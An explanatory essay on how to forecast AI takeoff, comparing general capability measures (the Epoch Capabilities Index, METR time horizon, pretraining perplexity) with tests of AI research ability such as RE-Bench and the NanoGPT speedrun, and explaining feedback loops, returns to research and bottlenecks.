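# General or research-specific: which AI capability measures should drive takeoff forecasts

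## What an AI takeoff forecast predicts, and what it needs to measure

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff forecast estimates how long that period will last, while a timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach human level. Some forecasters expect takeoff to last months and others expect decades. Many sceptics don't expect a takeoff at all.

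Most of the disagreement concerns the use of AI to do AI research and development (R&D). AI companies already use their own models for a good part of this work. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) cites a report by the developer Anthropic that AI systems completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Better models do better research, which in turn produces better models. How long takeoff lasts depends largely on how strong this feedback loop is.

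### Where the clock starts and stops

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the classic definition of takeoff as the period from human-level AI to superintelligence. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, researcher Ajeya Cotra complains that "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" are both hard to define. She prefers to time takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology. Other forecasters have used economic output.

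Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for the funder Open Philanthropy uses a different start and end point for the interval. Davidson measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from the switch and could complete it within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary, but one lucky success, such as self-driving cars, could meet a 5% threshold, and AI might already have transformed the economy by the time it reached 50%.

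Under this definition, takeoff ends about where it begins under Bostrom's. Davidson's median estimate for its length was roughly three years, and Davidson's best guess for the time from full automation of cognitive work to superintelligence was less than one year. The same framework therefore gives a takeoff of roughly three years or less than one, depending only on which interval is called takeoff.

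End points matter just as much in forecasts of AI's effects on the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation requires employers to use the machines, and the wording of such questions also affects the answers. Neither date is a takeoff forecast, but the 69-year gap shows how much a forecast can shift when only its target changes.

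### Milestones on the way

The term "human-level" is imprecise because AI reaches human level at different tasks at different times. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) replaces the term with a sequence of milestones, which much of the recent literature has adopted.

An automated coder is an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding without human coders. In its August 2026 forecast, the AI Futures Project tests for this by asking whether the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

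A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can also do the rest of the research. This requires research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

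A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the 2025 model's thought experiment, a TED-AI placed in the present day could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States if it had the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

The automated coder and the SAR are milestones for AI research, whereas TED-AI covers law, medicine, accountancy and all other desk work. Forecasting TED-AI from the research milestones requires a rule for converting skill at AI research into skill at everything, and the AI Futures Project describes the rule in its own model as "very rough". The rule now matters a good deal because, in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

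*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses "timelines" for the path up to an automated coder or superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and "takeoff" for the path from SAR to superintelligence.

### The feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into steps. It starts with a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one number. A higher score means more research labour, because a company can run many copies of the model and each copy does better work. According to GovAI, only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and copies running in parallel could add the equivalent of millions more.

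More labour then adds to total research effort. Labour is only one input, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, but the tests run on computer chips, so a researcher without chips cannot find out which ideas work. Finally, more research effort yields a model with a higher score, and the loop begins again.

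A loop of this kind always gives some speed-up. Davidson expects that full automation of AI research would make progress two or three times faster even if no further acceleration followed. The larger question is whether each turn of the loop takes less time than the one before. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this question for the case where the stock of chips stays fixed and only software improves. "Software" here includes network designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Self-sustaining acceleration under those conditions is called a software intelligence explosion. It could happen very fast because it wouldn't depend on building new factories.

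### Effective compute

A developer can build a better model by using more computing power for training or by finding more efficient algorithms. Forecasters combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In Davidson's illustration for Open Philanthropy, one arithmetic operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. The same chips running for the same time would then supply ten times the effective compute.

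The length of a takeoff then depends on how much more effective compute is needed and how fast effective compute grows. Davidson guessed that an AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of an AI able to perform 20% of them, with anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In the best-guess scenario, closing that gap took about 12 years with human investment alone. Including the feedback from AI automating a growing share of research and the wider economy cut the time to about five years. (The median of three years comes from running the model many times with uncertain inputs, some of which make the gap smaller.)

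Effective compute depends on how capability is measured. Calling a new algorithm ten times as efficient means that it reaches the same capability with a tenth of the compute, and "the same capability" needs a test, as the AI Futures Project points out in its August 2026 forecast. If an algorithm cuts the compute needed for programming by a factor of ten and for translation by a factor of three, the amount of effective compute it adds depends on the benchmark. A forecaster who works in effective compute has therefore already chosen a measure of capability, perhaps without noticing.

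### Returns to research

Better AI does more research, which speeds up further AI progress. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last. Economists who study growth summarise the balance between these effects in one number, the returns to research, or *r*. It is the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

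Suppose that AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and doubling software quality doubles the research done per month. Each doubling of software quality requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. Because the research done per month has also doubled, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, a formula that the AI Futures Project also uses.

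With *r* = 1.2, the ratio is 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. With *r* = 0.7, the ratio is 1.35, so each doubling takes about 35% more time. If the first doubling takes six months, the sequence runs as follows.

| Doubling time in months | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 24 |
| *r* = 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 30 |
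| *r* = 0.7 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 59 |

After one or two doublings, an observer could hardly tell these worlds apart. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better than at the start, take a little over three years with *r* = 1.2 and nearly 27 years with *r* = 0.7. The loop accelerates when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1, and forecasters' estimates fall on both sides.

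Taken literally, the formula with *r* = 1.2 implies infinitely many doublings within 55 months. That is impossible, so *r* must fall at some point as software approaches its limits. The example also assumes a fixed number of chips, but companies keep buying more, and enough new hardware can produce fast progress even if *r* is below 1.

### Bottlenecks

Doubling research labour may not double the research done, although we assumed it would in the worked example. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl formulated for computers that split a job among several processors, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

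If AI does 80 hours of a 100-hour research project 10 times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 8. The other 20 hours stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, those 20 hours would remain, so the project could be at most 5 times faster.

A shortage of chips can delay AI experiments, and training a new model can take months, however skilled its designers are. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model so that software improvements took effect only after a training run. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

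Amdahl's law is nonetheless a pessimistic model of research, because it treats the list of tasks as fixed. A company with abundant labour and scarce chips can switch to projects that need fewer experiments, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects some of that. A less pessimistic formula, which Tadepalli takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress, close to the 3.6 in the example above. With a hundred times the labour, Greenblatt's formula gives about 12.6 times the progress, compared with 4.8 for the example project, where a fifth of the work cannot be sped up.

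Forecasters will therefore find it difficult to tell a hard ceiling from a soft one using data from the early stages of automation. Davidson argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of compute, and that this rules out the strictest bottleneck views, though compute could still limit research later. The argument assumes that compute did not speed up along with labour. Tadepalli doubts this, because a company whose researchers had become more productive would have had a strong incentive to buy them more chips. If Tadepalli is right, the doubling is weaker evidence against those bottleneck views than Davidson supposes.

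### Driver and yardstick

A measure of AI ability can serve in a takeoff forecast as the driver, which feeds the loop and determines how fast the next improvement comes, or as the yardstick, whose growth the forecast is meant to predict. In Davidson's loop the ECI is both, since a general score is the input and a higher general score is the output. But one number may not suit both roles. If a model improved greatly at medicine and law but not at designing experiments, its general score would rise without speeding up AI research. A model that was superb at research engineering but gave poor legal advice would speed up the loop, with no immediate effect on legal work.

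Anthropic's safety policy distinguishes the measure of AI acceleration, overall capabilities, from a possible cause, the automation of AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of AI research must be a plausible cause.

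The ambiguity dates back to the first statement of the idea, in the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Although the definition covers every intellectual activity, the argument relies only on machine design. A machine with no gift for poetry or diplomacy would start the same explosion if it were good enough at designing machines. Good's further conclusion, that human intelligence "would be left far behind", would follow only if that machine's successors also improved at everything else.

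Sarma and colleagues regard the degree to which AI accelerates AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. This view leaves open how to measure that acceleration, and the choice of measure can move a forecast by decades. METR's note reports that when the AI Futures Project's model relied on time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a given probability), it could forecast the arrival of the automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2049. The whole range came from varying one setting, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier.

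Forecasters can extrapolate AI's general capability, its ability to do AI research, or how much it already speeds up human researchers. Which of these should a takeoff forecast be based on, and which should it be judged against?

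## Measures of general capability and whether they capture one ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and each one can distinguish between models only over a narrow range of ability. The early OpenAI models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's later o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, which tests common-sense reading of pronouns. Tracking general capability over several years therefore requires combining benchmarks or finding some other scale.

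### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model *m* a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. They assume that the model's score on the benchmark follows

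score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. Scores rise quickly once models reach the questions' level if the questions are about equally hard, and slowly if they range from easy to very hard.

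Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale they estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60, so its predicted score is σ(1.60), or 83%. They estimated GPT-5's capability at 2.65, which gives 93%. The table adds an invented benchmark, with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, to show that the same gap in capability can produce very different gaps in predicted scores.

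| Predicted score | WinoGrande | Invented harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (capability 1.60) | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (capability 2.65) | 93% | 65% |

Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities, difficulties and slopes, which nobody observes directly, from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They looked for the values that reproduced those scores with the least squared error. The scores covered only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if a chain of shared benchmarks connects them. To keep these connections strong, they dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

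The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, which is why Ho and colleagues had to fix WinoGrande's position on the scale. The published ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the 2025 paper equals roughly 24 ECI points. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model that scores 160 is not "twice as capable" as one that scores 80, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

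Under the logistic formula, each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by a constant. For example, an increase of 14 ECI points multiplies the odds on WinoGrande by about 1.8. The formula does not imply that each 14-point increase adds the same amount to a model's usefulness in a law firm or a laboratory.

The scale is least certain at the top. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores on them lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a small change in score corresponds to a large change in estimated difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

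### Latest scores and trend

Epoch AI tracks the models that set a new ECI record on release. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Among models without this training, the record rose by only 6 points a year.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, according to the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line, which uses data up to the start of September, stood at about 168 that week, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Fable 5.2 was at the upper edge of that interval, and the trend line would not reach 174 until about April 2027. One model is weak evidence of a new trend, but the evidence is slightly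 stronger because GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index within days.

Individual scores have a margin of error. Epoch AI gave the earlier Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The central estimates for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all fall inside that interval, so the index can't reliably rank models with similar scores. It is much better at showing progress over a year or more, when frontier scores rise by several times the margin of error.

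### Has progress accelerated?

Takeoff forecasters watch for an acceleration in these trends, since a strong feedback loop should eventually produce one. Epoch AI first reported an acceleration in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which found that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, a measure explained below, began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

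Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a later, more careful test using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola (the fastest), which goes to infinity at a finite date. They then fitted each curve to only the early data, compared its predictions with the next six months of data, and repeated this with progressively more data.

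Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and WeirdML V2 showed none. Across the three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models described the data most accurately. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

This pattern differs from the one a software intelligence explosion would produce. It suggests a single change of pace that came with a change of training method, at a time when AI did little AI research. But the test can't rule out continuing acceleration, because on each measure several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the data about as well. Such curves nearly match a straight line over six months but give very different forecasts over five years.

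The acceleration may also be narrower than the word "general" implies. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. This makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI suggests this may be why WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, but also notes that it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect an acceleration.

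### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty by the time that a task takes a skilled human. Its researchers time people on a set of tasks, let each model attempt the same tasks, and fit a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(*β* × ln(*h* / *t*)).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *β* controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the probability is one half. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of a difficulty inferred from other models' scores. The horizon measures task size in human time, and the model may finish a task much faster than the human did.

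For example, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50% reliability and one hour at 80%. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.53. The curve predicts a success rate of 67% on tasks that take a person three and a half hours and 41% on tasks that take 28 hours. A model with a 14-hour horizon therefore still fails on many much shorter tasks, and an employer who needs reliable work would care more about the one-hour figure.

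METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Its 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The post *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the update that horizons have doubled about every three and a half months among models released since 2024, or grown roughly tenfold each year. The trend also depends on the choice of a 50% success threshold. Readers of the post pointed out that 80% horizons jumped when reasoning models arrived and then seemed to return to roughly their earlier pace of growth, while 50% horizons kept climbing steeply. Some suspected that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

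By spring 2026, the tasks in METR's suite were too short to measure the best models well. Todd reports that the longest task took a person 30 hours, and estimates from other test results that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. A model at that level passes most of the suite, so its estimated horizon depends on a handful of very long tasks and on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond them. New tasks can fix this, but each one requires paying skilled people for a week or more of work.

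Time horizon is hard to classify as either general or research-specific. Its task suite is largely software, so a long horizon provides little direct evidence of ability in law or medicine. The suite doesn't test AI research either, because its tasks are well defined, whereas researchers spend much of their time deciding what is worth doing. Todd still prefers time horizon to any other single benchmark, because agentic coding (writing and running code over many steps without supervision) is very important to the feedback loop.

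The measure may not isolate task length, either. The post *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that METR's short tasks tend to be simple ones such as web searches, while its long tasks tend to require machine-learning expertise. A model could therefore gain a longer horizon by learning more about machine learning, without getting better at keeping a long project on track.

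This objection affects forecasts because many forecasters expect horizons to grow faster and faster. They argue that an AI with the planning and error-correction skills for a task of several weeks could also manage one of several months. Changing the setting that corresponds to this assumption moved the AI Futures Project's forecast arrival of an automated coder between 2028 and 2049. One reader of Todd's post replied that a junior programmer can build a major feature over several weeks but is still far from being able to lead a project of a million lines of code. The reply is a good one if long tasks require different knowledge as well as more persistence, in which case each doubling need not be easier than the last.

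In practice, time horizon has risen closely in step with broader measures of capability. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict the logarithm of the horizon and obtained an R² of 0.85, so the scores accounted for 85% of the variation between models. Individual benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, gave worse predictions than using no benchmark at all, even though METR's suite contains many software tasks. A broad average apparently tracked the horizon better than a narrow test with similar content.

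### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that uses no tasks. Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. The model then learns through reinforcement learning to solve problems, write working code and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how well pretraining went.

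To calculate a model's log-perplexity, also called its pretraining loss, a developer runs the model on text it has not seen and records the probability *p* that it gave to each fragment that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, and lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right fragment a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

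In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. He therefore wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure of progress and as a basis for limits. Each company would promise not to cross a given perplexity level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

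overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures that OpenAI released. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. Perplexity has one clear advantage over benchmarks, which is that models do not run out of questions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also captures better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss.

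*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

The ECI shows no similar acceleration at that date. Between February and August 2026 the record score rose from 156 to 162.5, roughly in line with the existing trend. A forecaster using perplexity would therefore date the latest acceleration to early 2026, while one using the ECI would date it to 2024, with perhaps another beginning in autumn 2026. The two measures need not accelerate at the same time, since nobody has shown that a given fall in loss corresponds to a fixed number of ECI points. OpenAI also measured loss on text from its own codebase, which may favour recent models trained on more code.

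Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 and published Anthropic's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses everything reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reproduces Kaplan's examples, which use capability scores from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

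| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so perplexity can rank models in the wrong order when they have had different amounts of reinforcement learning. Losses from different companies aren't comparable because each company measures them with its own code, but the slopes of their loss curves are comparable.

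Kaplan's other two objections concern caps on loss. A developer could change its loss figure by training the model or formatting the test differently, and a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be a more dangerous way to make progress. Neither objection matters much to a forecaster while no cap exists. Kaplan's first objection does matter, and Ivanov estimated the size of that problem in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*.

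Ivanov measured the base-model perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple equation predicted the models' ECI scores from that perplexity and their release dates. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved, so perplexity alone would miss about half of the recent progress in open-weight models. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code, which weakens the suspicion about OpenAI's choice of data. The leading companies' closed models may behave differently.

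Kaplan would combine indicators of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This is more complicated than using a single figure, but it can be done without assuming that one figure could be enough.

### Evidence for a common factor

All of these measures reduce a model to one number. Psychologists have argued about the same step since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Researchers can look for an equivalent in AI with principal component analysis or the related method of factor analysis. Principal component analysis takes a table of models' scores and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. The share of the total variation that this sum accounts for indicates how well one number summarises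 the table.

David Ilić applied factor analysis to two public leaderboards, one covering 1,232 models and the other 88, in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023). A single factor accounted for 85% of the variance, a much higher share than psychologists usually find in people. Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) and found instead that three factors described their data better than one. They interpreted these factors as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

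The studies disagree partly because the share of variance that the general factor explains depends on which models and tests are included. Many models on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies of a few originals, and the copies of a good original all score high on every test. Mixing tiny models with huge ones also produces a strong general factor, because more training improves nearly every score. Among a dozen leading models of similar size, the factor could explain far less of the variance.

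In late 2025, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham published *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a principal component analysis of more recent benchmark results. The first component was general capability. The second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", separated models like Anthropic's Claude, which were strong at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, from models with the opposite profile.

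The same split appears in the errors of the ECI's formula. Ho and colleagues admit that no single number can cleanly capture a model's abilities, but they assumed one could because that was the simplest approach to try. The formula worked fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise for different things.

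That specialisation matters for takeoff because agentic coding is closer to AI research than image recognition is. Todd guesses that Anthropic's AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's index, and would therefore watch Anthropic's version more closely. Two indices meant to measure general capability can give different signals about the feedback loop, depending on their mix of benchmarks.

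### What a common factor can justify

A strong common factor lets researchers compare models several years apart and estimate a model's score on a test it never took. For example, a model's results on ten benchmarks usually give a good idea of its result on an eleventh of a similar kind. But a common factor does not show that abilities improve at the same rate. Suppose four successive models score as follows.

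| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Legal advice | 20% | 22% | 24% | 26% |

The two rows are perfectly correlated, and a single component accounts for all the variation, yet coding improves ten times as fast as legal advice. The ECI formula allows for this because each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. Models can master one benchmark years before another even when both depend on the same capability number. "One-dimensional" capability therefore does not imply that AI will reach expert level everywhere at about the same time.

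The correlations also depend on how companies develop models, which could change. Newer models have had more computing power, more data and better algorithms, and companies have trained them on many subjects at once. Any two abilities that improve over time will be correlated across models, whether or not one helps the other. A company that spent its whole budget on improving AI research skills could produce a model whose other abilities don't improve at the same rate. Companies have a reason to try this because of the feedback loop in which AI that is better at research helps build better AI.

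Reinforcement learning has already changed how pretraining loss relates to capability. Before reasoning models, a lower pretraining loss was a fairly good guide to a better model. But GPT-4o and o3 had the same loss and scored 22 points apart, and the measures that accelerated were mostly in subjects where a computer can check the answers. An analyst could have found a strong common factor in 2023 scores and still had no way to predict which abilities the next training method would favour.

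Benchmarks also leave out much of what employers want. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A factor that accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores may account for much less of the variation in performance on work that no benchmark covers, such as choosing which experiments to run.

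## Tests of how well AI does AI research

General indices such as the ECI give little information about skills like choosing experiments, so several groups have tested models on AI research itself. Their 2026 results seem to conflict, largely because the tests cover different parts of a researcher's job. Agents have beaten human baselines for training small language models, but expert reviewers rejected the research papers that agents wrote.

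### The parts of a research project

A researcher chooses a question, designs an experiment to answer it, writes the code, runs it on a cluster of chips and interprets the results. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) divide research into almost the same steps in *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 research tasks for agents. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work into over sixty tasks.

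Suppose a team suspects that a model would learn faster by studying its own mistakes. The team has to decide whether the idea deserves a month of work, and pick a test model that takes little compute to train but is large enough for the result to carry over to larger models. It then has to write the training code, restart the run when a machine fails, and work out whether a two-point gain is real or due to chance.

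Forecasters usually class writing and running code as engineering, and the rest of AI research as research taste. Engineers get quick feedback because they see at once when code crashes. Feedback on taste can take months, so there is less of it to learn from. The boundary is blurred, because an engineer who watches a training run also needs a sense of which odd results matter. But it roughly matches how companies now divide the work between AI agents and people. According to the *Technical primer* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents write code, fix infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

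The distinction matters to a forecast because good coding saves researchers' time, while good taste in choosing experiments saves computing power. Suppose 10% of the experiments a human team chooses lead to an improvement, compared with 2% of those a model chooses. The humans can write code for 100 experiments a month and the model for 1,000.

| Improvements per month | Chips for 100 experiments | Chips for 1,000 experiments |
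|---|---|---|
| Humans choose and code | 10 | 10 |
| Humans choose, model codes | 10 | 100 |
| Model chooses and codes | 2 | 20 |

With few chips, the model adds nothing to the human team by coding, and it does much worse than the team if it also picks the experiments. With plenty of chips, it produces twice as many improvements as the humans even though it picks experiments poorly, because it can run enough of them to make up for 980 failures a month. The figure of 100 assumes that humans could choose 1,000 experiments as well as they choose 100, which is generous. Even a test that measured both of the model's skills perfectly could leave its value to a company unknown, because that value also depends on how many chips the company has.

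### RE-Bench and the tests of its generation

RE-Bench (Wijk et al.), which METR published in November 2024, is the best known of the early tests. It compared AI agents with human experts on seven tasks, including speeding up a piece of chip-level code and using small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total the experts scored about twice as high. The agents improved quickly and then stalled, while the experts kept finding improvements.

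RE-Bench covers designing, coding and running experiments, and some interpretation of the results, but METR chose the questions and gave every contestant a score to improve. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers less of the research process because agents reproduce published papers, whose authors have already chosen the question and the experiments.

Most of RE-Bench is now too easy for the best models. Its tasks take a person about eight hours, and METR included them in the task suite for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon. Todd's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was a 40-hour horizon. A model with that horizon would pass about 70% of eight-hour tasks if its success rate fell with task length as Claude Opus 4.6's did. Stronger models have appeared since. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities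 are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest without a top score, which is one way around a ceiling. Contestants train a small language model as fast as they can to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text, using eight chips of a standard type. Each record builds on the code of the last. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

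In April 2026 METR published *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, which classifies every record by how deep its idea was and where the idea came from. The ideas range from shallow ones, such as upgrading a software library, to deep ones, such as the Muon optimizer, a new way of adjusting a model's weights during training. Developers later used Muon in the far larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

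Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. Deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied that speed-up by only about 1.5. Ideas that contestants imported unchanged from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6 times.

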